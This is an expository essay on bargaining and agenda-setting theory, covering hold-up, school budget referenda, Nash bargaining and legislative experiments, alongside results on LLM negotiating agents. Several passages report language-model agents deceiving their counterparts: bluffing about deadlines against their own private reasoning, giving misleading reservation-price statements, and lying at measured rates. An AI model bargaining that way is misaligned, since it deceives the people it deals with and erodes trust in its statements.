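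An agent can also bluff about the limit. In an example from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent warns at turn 10 that both sides will end up with nothing unless they close the gap quickly. Its private reasoning shows that it knows 30 of the 40 turns remain.

People handle deadlines differently from the model pairs that were told theirs only once. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) described a "deadline effect" in laboratory bargaining, where agreements bunch up just before time runs out, even when changes to the set-up alter other parts of the outcome. The model pairs often let the deadline pass with a good offer on the table. Sehgal and colleagues did not run their task with people, though, so people might also do badly on it without a clock. Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019) found in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* that people's first proposals,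 concessions and settlements were very similar under different amounts of time pressure.

### Does the last proposer win?

The odd-even prediction appears to be untested in negotiations between language models. A proper test would keep the models, the opener and the discount factor fixed, change the limit from, say, four rounds to five, and check whether the surplus shifts to the other side. Sehgal and colleagues came close, using both odd and even turn limits and balancing which side opened, but they reported only deal rates for those runs. Sorting the existing transcripts by side might give a first answer.

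*GLEE* contains indirect evidence about the effect of a round limit. Its bargaining games either had a known limit of twelve rounds, which gives the second player the last proposal, or were open-ended. For two rational players with discount factors of 0.95, the limit would cut the first player's share from 51% to 24%. That would lower *GLEE*'s score for how even a split is by about 28 points, but the measured effect of the limit was less than one point. This average covers many combinations of discount factors, and the score counts a failed negotiation as perfectly fair, so it could miss a real effect. Still, the results show no sign that second players took most of the money. The games averaged fewer than three decisions each, so few can have come close to round twelve.

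The limit did lower efficiency, by about three to four points compared with open-ended bargaining. In *GLEE*'s price negotiations, however, a known ten-round limit produced the efficient result about four points more often than an open-ended game when buyer and seller didn't know each other's valuations. When they did, the two formats were within a point of each other.

Two smaller checks found little effect. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) varied the number of bargaining turns in 100 cases and found slight gains in agreement, while satisfaction and the risk of litigation stayed largely stable. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) mainly used simultaneous offers, so nobody made the last proposal, and reports that a few preliminary runs with alternating offers looked similar.

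The closest thing to a direct test is several model generations old. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) compared the ordinary ultimatum game with a version in which the second player could reject the first offer and make a final one. In both versions, GPT-4 had to respond to a last offer of between 0 and 10 units, with 20 trials at each amount. It accepted almost any positive amount in the ordinary game. In the longer game, it became less likely to accept as the offer got smaller, even though refusing still meant getting nothing. GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning, so it had probably memorised the standard answer and failed to apply it to a slightly different game. The experimenters chose the final offers, so the test shows how GPT-4 responds to a last offer but not what it would ask for if it made one.

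*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) re-examined laboratory data from one-stage and two-stage offer games and found that people also depart consistently from backward induction, and that a concern for fairness doesn't fully explain why. If GPT-4's successors bargained like people, the odd-even effect would be much weaker than the table suggests.

### Naming the price after the money is spent

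The newest models no longer bargain like people, at least in short games with explicit rules. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a case where the final offer determines whether there is much surplus to divide. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a machine for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The seller has no other buyer and no better use for the machine, so if the buyer names the price after the seller has spent the money, it can offer almost nothing. A seller who foresees this doesn't adapt the machine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

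Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played the game under several contracts, with 288 games for each. The human figures come from a laboratory experiment that Hoppe and Schmitz published in 2011.

| Contract | How the price is settled | People: seller invested | Models: seller invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buyer makes a final offer | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | Sale at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
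| Option | Buyer takes $15,000 or there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | Buyer takes $15,000 or makes its own final offer | 67.2% | 0% |

The two options differ only in whether the buyer may replace the agreed price with a final offer of its own. When the models played each other, the seller invested in every game under the plain option and in none under the renegotiable one. Under the plain option, each side earns $7,000. Under the renegotiable one, the seller leaves the machine as it is, and the buyer pays zero or $1,000 for something worth $10,000. The buyer is then $2,000 to $3,000 better off, but the total gain falls from $14,000 to $10,000. A buyer who could choose the contract would therefore prefer the renegotiable one, if the seller agreed to sign it.

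The final proposer took nearly everything in these games. When the buyer could name a price, almost all offers were zero or one unit of currency. Every game ended in a sale when both sides were under a contract of this kind or neither was.

The prompts spelled out the rules and told each agent to maximise profit, which favours textbook play, but removing the profit instruction did not change any investment rate. Yao and colleagues also changed the numbers so that the buyer would exercise the plain option even if the machine were unadapted, which made adapting it a waste of money. None of the 48 sellers adapted, so they weren't just applying a rule that options protect investment. GPT-4's trouble with a slightly altered ultimatum game thus looks like a poor guide to how current models play. But these games last only a few moves, so they don't show whether two models would reason backwards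 from a fifth or tenth round of offers.

A separate experiment varied who names the final price. This time the buyer invested, choosing a level from 0 to 3, and a simple program played the seller. The program named the price after seeing the investment in half the decisions, and the buyer named it in the other half. Opus 5.5 and Sol chose the most profitable level in all 768 decisions, which meant investing nothing when the program named the price and an average of 2.2 when they named it themselves.

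Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also almost never invested when the program had the final offer. When they had it themselves, they often used it poorly. The best possible payoff averaged $137,000, and Haiku fell short of it by $31,800 and Luna by $88,900, mostly because they offered to pay far more than the minimum the program would have accepted. When the prompt explained how the program would respond, the shortfalls dropped to $5,100 and $37,200.

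## Disagreement points: the Oregon school budget votes

The buyer's final offer was powerful in the hold-up game because the seller had no other customer. If another customer had been willing to pay $6,000 for the machine, the buyer would have had to offer at least that much. The power of a final offer therefore depends on the disagreement point, which a law sometimes fixes long before anyone makes an offer. In the 1970s, Oregon voters who rejected a school budget got a fallback budget calculated from a figure for 1916.

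### One proposal and a fixed fallback

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled a public body that wants to spend as much as possible and writes the only proposal on the ballot. They call this body the agenda setter, and their main example is a school board. Voters can approve the board's budget or reject it and get the fallback budget, but they can't amend it or propose a rival.

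Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 100, and every voter dislikes a budget above their ideal as much as one the same amount below it. The board's proposal passes if the median voter finds it no worse than the fallback. With a fallback of 90, the median voter will accept anything up to 110, which is equally far from 100. With a fallback of 60, the limit rises to 140. For any fallback f below 100, the board can get 200 − f. If the fallback is above 100, say 120, no majority will approve more and the board won't propose less, so the budget stays at 120.

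If anyone could propose a budget, competition would lead to 100 whatever the fallback was. The extra 40 points in the second case therefore come from the board's monopoly on proposals combined with a bad fallback. Voters never receive the fallback in this model, but a worse one still costs them money.

Requiring voters to approve more of the budget, which seems to protect taxpayers, can therefore lead to higher spending. If the law lets the board spend 90 without a vote, the budget is 110, but if every dollar needs a vote, the fallback is zero and the budget is 200. Romer and Rosenthal made the same point about "zero-base budgeting", a proposal then before Congress to make federal programmes justify their whole budget every few years. If Congress would never let a programme end, the threat of a zero budget helps the agency.

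Their other example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one, as long as it is worth replacing.

The model assumes that the board knows exactly what voters will accept and wants as much money as it can get. A board with an ideal budget would ask for no more than that amount. If its ideal were 130, a fallback of 60 would lead to a budget of 130 instead of 140.

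### Oregon in 1971

Oregon law let each school district raise a certain sum without voter approval, and this was the fallback if voters rejected the board's budget. The sum started from a 1916 base and grew by 6% a year, so it did not depend on current spending and the board couldn't change it. Bases varied widely, and many districts had none. If boards used the fallback as a threat, districts with a small base should have larger budgets, other things being equal. The base should make no difference if boards proposed what the median voter wanted.

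In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year. They fitted equations for the proposed spending per student and for the vote, controlling for household income, the local tax cost of an extra dollar of spending and the number of students per household. They also estimated a threshold below which the fallback was too small to keep the schools open. A board's threat is strongest below that threshold, and in some districts schools did close for months after voters rejected the budget.

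The estimated threshold was $211 per student, compared with an average proposal of $957. Districts just below the threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25% for this difference. In the same equation, household income would have to be about 19% higher to raise proposals by as much.

Above the threshold, proposals rose with the fallback, though the simple model predicts that they should fall. A fallback 10% higher went with a proposal about 1.8% higher. On these estimates, a district with a fallback of about $430 would propose as much as one that couldn't open its schools. Romer and Rosenthal had suggested in 1979 that uncertainty about turnout could make proposals either rise or fall with the fallback, so this result neither refutes nor supports the theory. The best evidence for the board's threat is the jump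 at the threshold.

The outcome also depended on what voters believed the fallback was. Districts would have kept state aid averaging $229 per student if the budget failed, but voters behaved as if this money didn't exist. If they had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) extended the theory to cases where only the setter knows what a no vote would bring. Voters then have to infer from the proposal how bad the fallback is.

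Boards knew less about their voters than the monopolists in the 1978 model. A board that knew its voters perfectly would win every vote narrowly, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first one. Ladha and colleagues estimated that asking for $50 per student too much would cut the expected yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%. Defeated boards could try again, and in theory they should have asked for less each time. But 16 of the 42 resubmitted the same proposal, three asked for more, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. Even so, 25 of the 42 won on the second attempt. Turnout may have been higher by then, and Ladha and colleagues suggest that some opponents changed their minds as school closure came nearer.

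### Later tests of the setter model

Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 New York school districts and found that large districts behaved like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found something similar in Oregon between 1981 and 1986. Large districts used low fallback budgets and the implied threat of closure to get larger budgets than the median voter wanted, though the median voter's characteristics also affected spending.

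These comparisons are all between districts, which may differ in ways the equations miss. A change in Oregon's law came closer to a swap test. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed a district at least the previous year's budget in dollars if its voters rejected the proposed one. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the guarantee sharply limited boards' ability to use the fallback as a threat. The state and the voting procedure stayed the same, although other things may have changed over those years.

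The effect of the fallback also depends on how often the setter may propose. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove that a setter who can make a series of proposals, each against the winner of the last vote, gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback. This holds if the choices are varied enough, as when a legislature divides money among groups.

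### Nash's solution

The school board makes the only offer, so it can push voters all the way down to their fallback. When both sides can bargain, the usual benchmark is a solution that John Nash published in 1950. Nash did not model offers or rounds. He set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet:

- The parties leave no gain unused.
- Parties in identical positions get equal amounts.
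- The units in which each party measures its payoff make no difference.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

Suppose A and B divide 100 points. If both get nothing without a deal, the product is largest at 50 each, where it is 2,500. Now suppose A keeps 40 points if the talks fail. At a split of 70 to 30, A gains 30 and B gains 30, for a product of 900. At 60 to 40 or 80 to 20 it is only 800. The solution is therefore 70 to 30: each party first receives its fallback, and then they share the remaining 60 points equally. If A's fallback is a and B's is b, A gets

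(100 + a − b) / 2

Each point added to a party's fallback raises what it gets in the deal by half a point. In the school board example, each point taken off the voters' fallback gave the board a full point, because the voters could not bargain over the rest.

In 1953 Nash extended the theory to parties who can choose what happens if talks fail. Each commits to a threat, the two threats together set the disagreement point, and the parties split the gains as before. Under the formula, A wants the difference a − b to be as large as possible, even if a itself falls. Suppose both parties have a fallback of 40, so they split 50 to 50. If A can commit to a threat that would leave A with 30 and B with 10, A gets 60 points in the deal. Carrying out the threat would leave A 10 points worse off and B 30 points worse off. This assumes that A would carry it out. If B thinks A is bluffing, the disagreement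 point stays at 40 each.

### When a 40-point exit is worth nothing

Negotiators often treat an outside option, such as an offer from another buyer, as the fallback in Nash's formula, which can be a mistake. Suppose A and B trade offers as in Rubinstein's model, both are very patient, and B can leave after refusing any offer. Without an exit, B expects about 50 points. An exit worth 40 doesn't change that, because A knows B would do better by staying and can ignore a threat to leave. If the exit is worth 60, B will leave for anything less, so A has to offer 60, but no more.

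The same 40 points have a different effect if B can't choose when to take them. Suppose each refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks for good, which would leave B with 40 points and A with none. B then has less to lose from a refusal than A does, which improves B's terms from the start. As the risk per refusal shrinks toward zero, B's share approaches the 70 points in Nash's solution.

| Value of B's alternative | B's share if B may leave when it likes | B's share if talks may break down by chance |
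|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the outside-option prediction in a laboratory experiment published in 1989. Pairs of people bargained over £7 by alternating offers, and the second player could leave for an outside option worth nothing, £2 or £4. If people share the gains over the outside option equally, a £2 option should raise the second player's share from £3.50 to £4.50. If they reason as in Rubinstein's model, the £2 option should make no difference, and a £4 option should raise the share only to £4. The results fitted Rubinstein's model better than an equal split of the gains.

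So the same outside offer can be worth 20 extra points to a negotiator or none, depending on the protocol's rules for ending talks. If a firm tells its negotiating agent "you have another offer worth 40", the agent also needs to know those rules.

### Language models with something to fall back on

In experiments with language models, the fallback is usually a reservation price, the worst price at which a party would still trade. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the buyer's reservation price is what the same goods would cost on the open market, and the seller's is what they would sell for there. Five models each played 320 negotiations over cheap groceries and household goods, with new reservation prices each time.

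When both agents knew both reservation prices, each model's average deal was close to Nash's solution, which here is the midpoint between the two prices. The largest average deviation was about 7% of the surplus. This suggests that improving one side's alternative shifts the price by about half the improvement. The averages don't prove this, because deviations in opposite directions could cancel out. The experimenters drew new reservation prices for every negotiation, so they could check by comparing each deal with the midpoint of its own pair of prices.

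When one agent knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own, the less informed agent got more of the surplus with every model. In theory, the agent that knows both prices should get most of it. Uninformed buyers got 58% to 70% of the surplus, and uninformed sellers got 62% to 68%. *Used Car Salesbots?* attributes this to the uninformed side making ambitious offers and the informed side conceding towards them. If this holds in real markets, an agent may gain nothing from learning the other side's reservation price, and might even do worse.

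The informed agents also weren't honest about their own fallbacks. GPT-5.2, itself one of the five bargaining models, rated their statements from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for full openness even against their own interest. A score of 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, which corresponds to misleading statements that are technically true. In one example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose reservation price was $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The informed agents still got the smaller share. Training models to maximise profit made them better at bargaining but less honest.

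Nearly all of these negotiations ended in a deal, and a worthwhile deal always existed, so they can't show whether models walk away when they should. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on business school exercises, tested this before admitting models. It began with 326 chat models. In one screening exercise, the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, and a model had to refuse reliably to stay in. Other stages checked whether the model worked through its programming interface and could complete a deal without accepting terms worse than its fallback. The final set had 13 models. The *PieArena* scores therefore come mostly from models that had already shown they could refuse a deal, and they provide little evidence about the many models that the screening removed.

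Each side in *PieArena* has a private fallback, which it receives if six rounds pass without a deal. Zhu and colleagues measured how often models lied, whether about their fallbacks or something else. The rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, while the rates for xAI's models were in the single digits or low double digits.

Zhang and colleagues likewise included negotiations in which no price is acceptable to both sides, and scored them separately. If only the number of deals counted, an agent that closed every deal would look excellent, even when some of those deals lost its owner money. Both sides always get zero if the talks fail, so the set-up tests whether an agent respects its limit but not whether it can use a good alternative as leverage.

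Older and smaller models have trouble even with a fallback of zero. The baseline models in Liang and Xu's experiment sometimes signed supply contracts at an expected loss. By contrast, the representative in Ali's committee game used its fallback correctly when it voted down a plan that was worse.

None of these experiments raises one agent's fallback while keeping the item, the models and the information fixed, so they don't show whether an agent with a 40-point fallback would get 70 points, or whether it would recognise that an exit it would never use gives it no leverage. A direct test would give the agent a fallback worth 0, 40 or 60 points. In half the negotiations it could leave and take the fallback at any time, and in the other half it would get the fallback only if a random event ended the talks. Agents with the 40-point fallback that got 70 points in both halves would be using Nash's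 formula regardless of the protocol.

### Is the fallback part of the procedure?

The fallback can reasonably be called a rule. Oregon's 1916 formula had nothing to do with what schooling was worth in 1971. When the state changed the formula in 1987, the change did not immediately make any school better or worse, but boards lost much of their power over voters. The designer of a system of AI agents makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether a failed vote keeps last year's plan or gives everyone zero.

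The opposite view is that an agent with a better alternative deserves a better price. If another buyer will pay a seller $40 for an item, selling it for $30 leaves the seller worse off, whatever the rules of the talks. We also can't say how large the surplus from a deal is without knowing what happens if the talks fail.

Both views are right about their own examples. A useful test is whether the fallback would still exist under a different protocol. Another buyer's offer is part of the merits because it would remain if the parties switched from alternating offers to sealed bids. The 1916 base existed only because the law specified it, which makes it part of the procedure. The old bridge is harder to classify, since its condition is a fact about the world but raises the price of the new one only because the highway department controls the ballot.

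Even when a party's fallback is part of the merits, the protocol determines how much it counts. A party with an outside offer of 40 points gets 70 points if talks can break down by chance and 50 if it has to choose to leave, and that 20-point difference comes from the protocol.

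## Proposal rights and voting order in human committees and legislatures

An Oregon school board put one budget to the voters, who could only accept or reject it. In most committees and legislatures, members vote on several options in sequence, may propose their own and can reopen questions they have already voted on. The rules on each of these affect who gets what, and researchers have measured some of the effects in laboratory experiments and in the US Congress.

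### A majority cycle

Suppose three committee members rank three options:

- A ranks x first, then y, then z.
- B ranks y first, then z, then x.
- C ranks z first, then x, then y.

Voters A and C prefer x to y, A and B prefer y to z, and B and C prefer z to x. Every option loses to one of the others by two votes to one, which is called a majority cycle.

Suppose the chair puts y against z, then the winner against x. If members vote sincerely, choosing the option they prefer in each pair, y beats z and then x beats y.

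Members who look ahead vote differently. They know that x would beat y in the second vote but lose to z, so they treat the first vote as a choice between x and z. B prefers y to z but votes for z, because a win for y would lead to x, B's last choice. C also votes for z, which wins both votes.

| First vote | Second vote | Winner if members are sincere | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
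| y against z | Winner against x | x | z |
| x against z | Winner against y | y | x |
| x against y | Winner against z | z | y |

When members vote sincerely, the option that the chair holds back for the second vote wins, so a chair who wants x should hold back x. When members are farsighted, the winner is the option that would beat the one held back, so the chair should hold back y, which x would beat. In both cases, the chair can get any of the three results by choosing the right order.

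If merit means what a majority wants, the order of votes didn't keep the best option from winning here, because whichever option wins, two of the three members would have preferred another.

Cycles are uncommon with few voters and few options. If three people each ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce a cycle. Cycles become much harder to avoid when a decision has several parts, or when members are dividing money.

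### McKelvey's theorem

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied votes on policies with at least two dimensions, such as spending on roads and spending on schools, where each voter prefers policies closer to their ideal combination. He proved that a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other, unless the voters' ideals balance so exactly that one policy can't lose. An agenda setter who chooses the sequence of proposals can therefore start from any policy and end with her favourite.

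The setter has to know the voters' preferences, face no rival proposals and be able to call as many votes as the chain needs. The voters have to vote sincerely at every step, comparing only the two policies in front of them.

Dividing money works in much the same way. Suppose A, B and C hold 34, 33 and 33 points, and only C may propose changes. C first proposes a division of 0, 34 and 66. B gains a point and C gains 33, so it passes by two votes to one. C then proposes 1, 0 and 99, which passes with votes from A and C. After two majority votes, A and B have each lost 33 points.

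### A flying club chooses its aircraft

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine describe how they tried to influence a real vote through its agenda. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and make-up of its fleet. They designed an agenda to lead the club to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

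One meeting can't show that the agenda caused the result, since the members might have picked the same fleet anyway. Plott and Levine then ran committees in the laboratory, where an experimenter can keep the members' interests fixed and change only the agenda. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone can be enough to control the decision. They didn't know how wide that range was, or exactly why the agenda had so much influence.

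An agenda that breaks a decision into questions can defeat the option a majority prefers to each alternative, even without a majority cycle. Suppose five members choose between a small, a medium and a large fleet. Two rank them small, medium, large, and two rank them large, medium, small. The fifth ranks them medium, small, large. A medium fleet would beat either alternative by three votes to two. But if the chair first asks whether to adopt the medium fleet or to choose between the other two, and members vote for the side that contains their favourite, the medium fleet loses by four votes to one. The small fleet then beats the large one.

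### The price of a vote

The setters discussed so far had sole control of the agenda. In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn published a model of a legislature in which a lottery among all members picks one to propose a division of a fixed sum. The members vote on the proposal immediately. If it fails, the process repeats until one passes.

Suppose there are three members, a proposal needs two votes to pass, and delay does not reduce the value of the sum. Before each lottery the members are in identical positions, so each expects a third of the sum on average. A member will therefore accept an offer of a third. The proposer needs only one vote besides her own, so she gives a third to one member and nothing to the other, and keeps two thirds.

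In Rubinstein's model, proposing first gives almost no advantage when both players are very patient. In the Baron-Ferejohn model, it remains valuable however patient the members are, because under majority rule anyone who refuses an offer may get nothing in the next round. If all three members had to agree and were very patient, the proposer would keep only about a third, the same as each of the others.

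With n members, q votes needed to pass a proposal and a discount factor d, the proposer keeps

1 − (q − 1)·d/n

as *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the laboratory evidence, explains. In a large legislature with simple majority rule and no discounting, that is about half of everything. The formula assumes that members ignore what happened in earlier rounds. If they may reward or punish past behaviour, and are numerous and patient enough, rational players could settle on any division at all.

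### Open and closed rules in the laboratory

Under the closed rule described so far, nobody can amend the proposal. Under an open rule, the lottery picks a second member, who can either call a vote on the proposal or offer a different division. Members then vote between the two divisions, and the winner goes into the next round. A member who would get nothing will amend if given the chance. Refusing an offer is also less risky than under a closed rule, because a member left out of a later proposal may be able to amend it. The proposer therefore has to offer a larger share for each vote.

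In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested both rules with groups of five students dividing $25. The sum shrank by 20% after each round that ended without a final agreement. Four sessions used each rule, and most had 15 divisions. The students changed identities between divisions so that nobody could build a reputation. The observed shares below come from proposals that passed.

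| | Closed rule, theory | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, theory | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17.00 | $8.30 | $13.00 | $6.21 |
| Next-highest share | $4.00 | $6.62 | $6.00 | $5.47 |
| Passed in round one | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

An equal split would give each student $5. Under the closed rule, proposers got $3.30 more than that, about a quarter of the advantage the theory predicts. Under the open rule, they got $1.21 more, about 15% of the predicted advantage. Allowing amendments therefore cost proposers about $2, half the predicted amount.

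Results under the two rules were similar at first and diverged with practice. In the last five divisions, 65% of closed-rule proposals left two members with $2 or less between them, compared with 4% under the open rule. By then, closed-rule proposers were asking for $9 to $10. Under the open rule, proposers usually bought extra votes to avoid an amendment, and given how little they asked for, this was their best strategy. Spreading the money over four or five members earned them just over $6 on average, while the smaller coalition in the theory would have earned them about $5.

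Closed-rule proposers got much less than $17 partly because of how voters responded to low offers. Voters rejected every share below $4, turned down about three in ten offers between $4 and $5, and accepted nearly every share of $5 or more. Refusing $4 cost a voter nothing on average, because a fifth of the remaining $20 was also $4. Frechette and colleagues think the students used an equal share as a rule of thumb for what was fair. Proposing a split of $17, $4 and $4 would have been too risky, with an expected payoff of only $7.76 for the proposer.

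The proposers' own restraint also contributed. Almost no one proposed a split of $15, $5 and $5, even though it would have earned the proposer $13.38 on average, given how people voted.

A second experiment had 25 divisions and included a player who followed a program designed to make greedier offers. The students knew that one player was following a program, but not which player or what the program did. Proposers' demands rose to about $12 by the end. The programmed player proposed a split of $15, $5 and $5 three times, and the split passed each time. In three other divisions, that player offered the partners only $4 or $4.50, and they all refused.

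It's not clear that these voters were punishing greed, because their own share explained nearly all of their votes. The proposer's share had no statistically clear effect in the first experiment and a weak negative one in the second. Students who got $5 or more readily voted for divisions that left two others with nothing. The main limit on the proposer was the smallest share each partner would accept, which was a little higher than the theory assumes.

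When Baranski and Morton pooled data from many tests of the Baron-Ferejohn model, proposers again gained from their position, but by less than predicted. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* also covers protocol changes that strengthen or weaken the proposer. When five-member committees could exchange private messages before the proposal, members competed for a place in the coalition by offering to accept smaller shares, and the proposer's share rose considerably. Under unanimity, members instead used such messages to discuss fairness, which led to more equal divisions. A veto was worth more than the right to propose. In three-member committees where one member could block any deal, that member did better than the others, and proposers without a veto often failed to pass their first offer.

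### Highway projects in Congress

Students dividing $25 may behave differently from politicians dividing billions. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Knight (2004) studied two US highway bills, from 1991 and 1998, in which the House of Representatives set aside $5 billion and $8 billion for projects in particular districts. The transportation committee drew up both lists of projects. Members could submit amendments to the bills, but the House considered only 12 of more than 50 in 1991 and 6 of more than 30 in 1998. Nobody could offer a rival list. In 1998 the House voted on whether to remove all the projects, and it kept them by 337 votes to 79.

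| | 1991 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 55 | 72 |
| Average for a committee member's district | $54.8 million | $38.5 million |
| Average for any other district | $6.1 million | $13.8 million |
| Other districts with no project | 62% | 21% |

Members were sometimes explicitly offered project funding in exchange for their votes. Steve Largent, a representative from Oklahoma, said his office was offered $15 million (in 1998 dollars) for projects in Tulsa and he replied that his vote was not for sale. The offer was close to the 1998 average for members outside the committee.

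Committee members may have received more project money simply because their districts needed more roads. Committee membership alone accounted for 25% of the variation in project money in 1991 and 30% in 1998. When Knight added each district's area, urban share, income and types of employment, these figures rose only to 26% and 33%. Those are crude measures of need because they leave out the condition of the roads. A better check compares the same districts across the two bills. Between 1991 and 1998, 35 of the districts that Knight could match gained a seat on the committee and 26 lost one. Having a seat was associated with about $33 million more in projects. This comparison is close to a swap test, although district borders changed and members may have joined or left the committee for reasons related to roads.

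The theory's exact predictions were less accurate. Given the number of districts that received money, a committee seat should have been worth at least $57 million in 1991, but the estimate was $49 million. The 1998 estimate of $25 million was above the predicted minimum of $20 million. The 1998 coalition was also far larger than necessary, with projects in 82% of districts. Knight suggests that the committee may have funded extra districts to protect the projects against the attempt to strip them out. President Clinton had also threatened a veto, but Congress can override one with two thirds of the votes, so the threat doesn't seem to explain a coalition this large.

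The House itself approved the limits on amendments, by 302 votes to 102 in 1991 and 357 to 61 in 1998. Members outside the committee thus voted to give up their own right to amend. The committee had already published its list of projects, and members with more project money were more likely to vote for the limits, since an open rule would have put that money at risk. In this case the agenda setter used the contents of the proposal to win support for the procedure.

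### The last proposer

In the Baron-Ferejohn model, bargaining ends as soon as a proposal passes. Real legislatures can pass a tax law one year and replace it the next, before all of it has taken effect. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2006) studies a procedure that allows this kind of revision. Members propose in turn, each proposal that wins a vote becomes the new fallback, and whatever policy is in place after the last round takes effect.

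They found that the last proposer can be a dictator. Suppose five members, A to E, each want a local project, and E proposes last. A project is worth 4 to the member who gets it and costs every member 1, so the group pays 5 for something worth 4.

In the last round, E can always win a majority for a list containing E's own project and at most two others. If nothing has passed by then, for example, E proposes projects for A, B and E. Those three gain 1 each and outvote C and D, who lose 3 each. The others foresee this in the earlier rounds. They can't stop E's project, but they can still affect how many others pass with it. If someone proposes E's project alone in the second-to-last round, C and D vote for it along with E, because losing 1 is better than losing 3. E gains 3 and the other four lose 1 each, although all four would have preferred no projects.

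Bernheim and colleagues prove this for groups of five or more when E also has an earlier turn, or when more than a bare majority of members get to propose. Giving more members a turn therefore helps guarantee that the last proposer wins, even though it sounds fairer. The proof assumes that everyone knows the order of proposers and the number of rounds. In a large group, the last proposer almost certainly gets her way even if members know much less.

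The last proposer loses this power if one option would beat every other in a majority vote. That option wins whatever the order of proposals, provided that a majority of the members get a turn to propose or that one proposer likes it best. Once someone has proposed it, the majority that prefers it to any given alternative has no reason to let that alternative replace it. Proposing last matters so much for local projects because no list of projects would beat every other list.

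### A setter who adapts

McKelvey's agenda setter needed voters who never learned. In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that farsighted voters greatly restrict a setter who has to announce her whole agenda in advance. Ali and colleagues studied a setter who makes every proposal and can adapt each one to the result of the last vote. They proved that this flexibility can remove the restriction.

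C's proposals in the example of 100 points show how this works. Suppose that A and B now look ahead, and that there are exactly two rounds. If C's first proposal of 0, 34 and 66 fails, C can make the same proposal again in the last round, and B will accept it because it gives B one point more than the starting division. A would then get nothing. If the first proposal passes, C's second one will be 1, 0 and 99, which leaves A with one point. A therefore votes for a proposal that gives A nothing, because it leads to one point instead of none. C makes the same two proposals as before and again gets 99 points, but this time A's vote carries the first proposal instead of B's. (The setter in the published model has no vote, and three rounds are enough for her to take everything when the group is dividing money by majority rule.)

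The general condition is that for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call such a choice manipulable. A choice about one quantity usually isn't manipulable. Once a school budget lies between the median voter's ideal and the board's, any change the board would like makes the median voter worse off, so extra rounds don't help the board. With three or more separate dimensions, the condition almost always holds. A setter can therefore gain by tying a simple question to other issues, even ones on which she already has what she wants. Allowing payments between members has the same effect, even if she never pays anyone.

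In theory, an agenda setter can get her ideal policy even when the voters nearly agree with each other and she wants something very different. If she had to publish her agenda in advance, she could shift such a group's decision only slightly.

Adapting can also put the setter at a disadvantage. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which the choice isn't manipulable. The setter could get her favourite option by committing to propose something worse for the majority if they reject it. Without that commitment, the voters know she would rather propose her second choice after a rejection, so they reject her favourite to get it.

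These results also depend on a deadline. If the group can keep reopening the question forever, the setter has far less power, because voters can't count on any deal lasting. She does best with a moderate number of rounds, more than one but with a definite end. Ali and colleagues point out that without a deadline, she would gain by inventing one. Veto rights also weaken her. If A and B both had to agree, C could not have taken nearly everything.

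The theory also assumes that voters will accept very small shares. A has to accept one point out of 100, whereas the students in the laboratory turned down every offer below 16% of the total. Suppose A and B will each accept exactly 20 points but vote against any final outcome that gives them less, unless refusing would get them nothing better. C can still offer A 20 points in the second round and keep 80. A fairness norm of this size reduces C's share by 19 points and leaves C with most of its power.

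C also needs to know how the others reason. The first proposal passes if A and B both vote sincerely, because B gains a point, and it passes if both look ahead, because A expects to gain one. It fails if A is sincere and B looks ahead. A then votes no because the proposal would take 34 points from it, and B votes no because the next proposal would leave it with nothing. C gets 66 points in the last round instead of 99. A committee of different language models could easily include both sincere and forward-looking voters.

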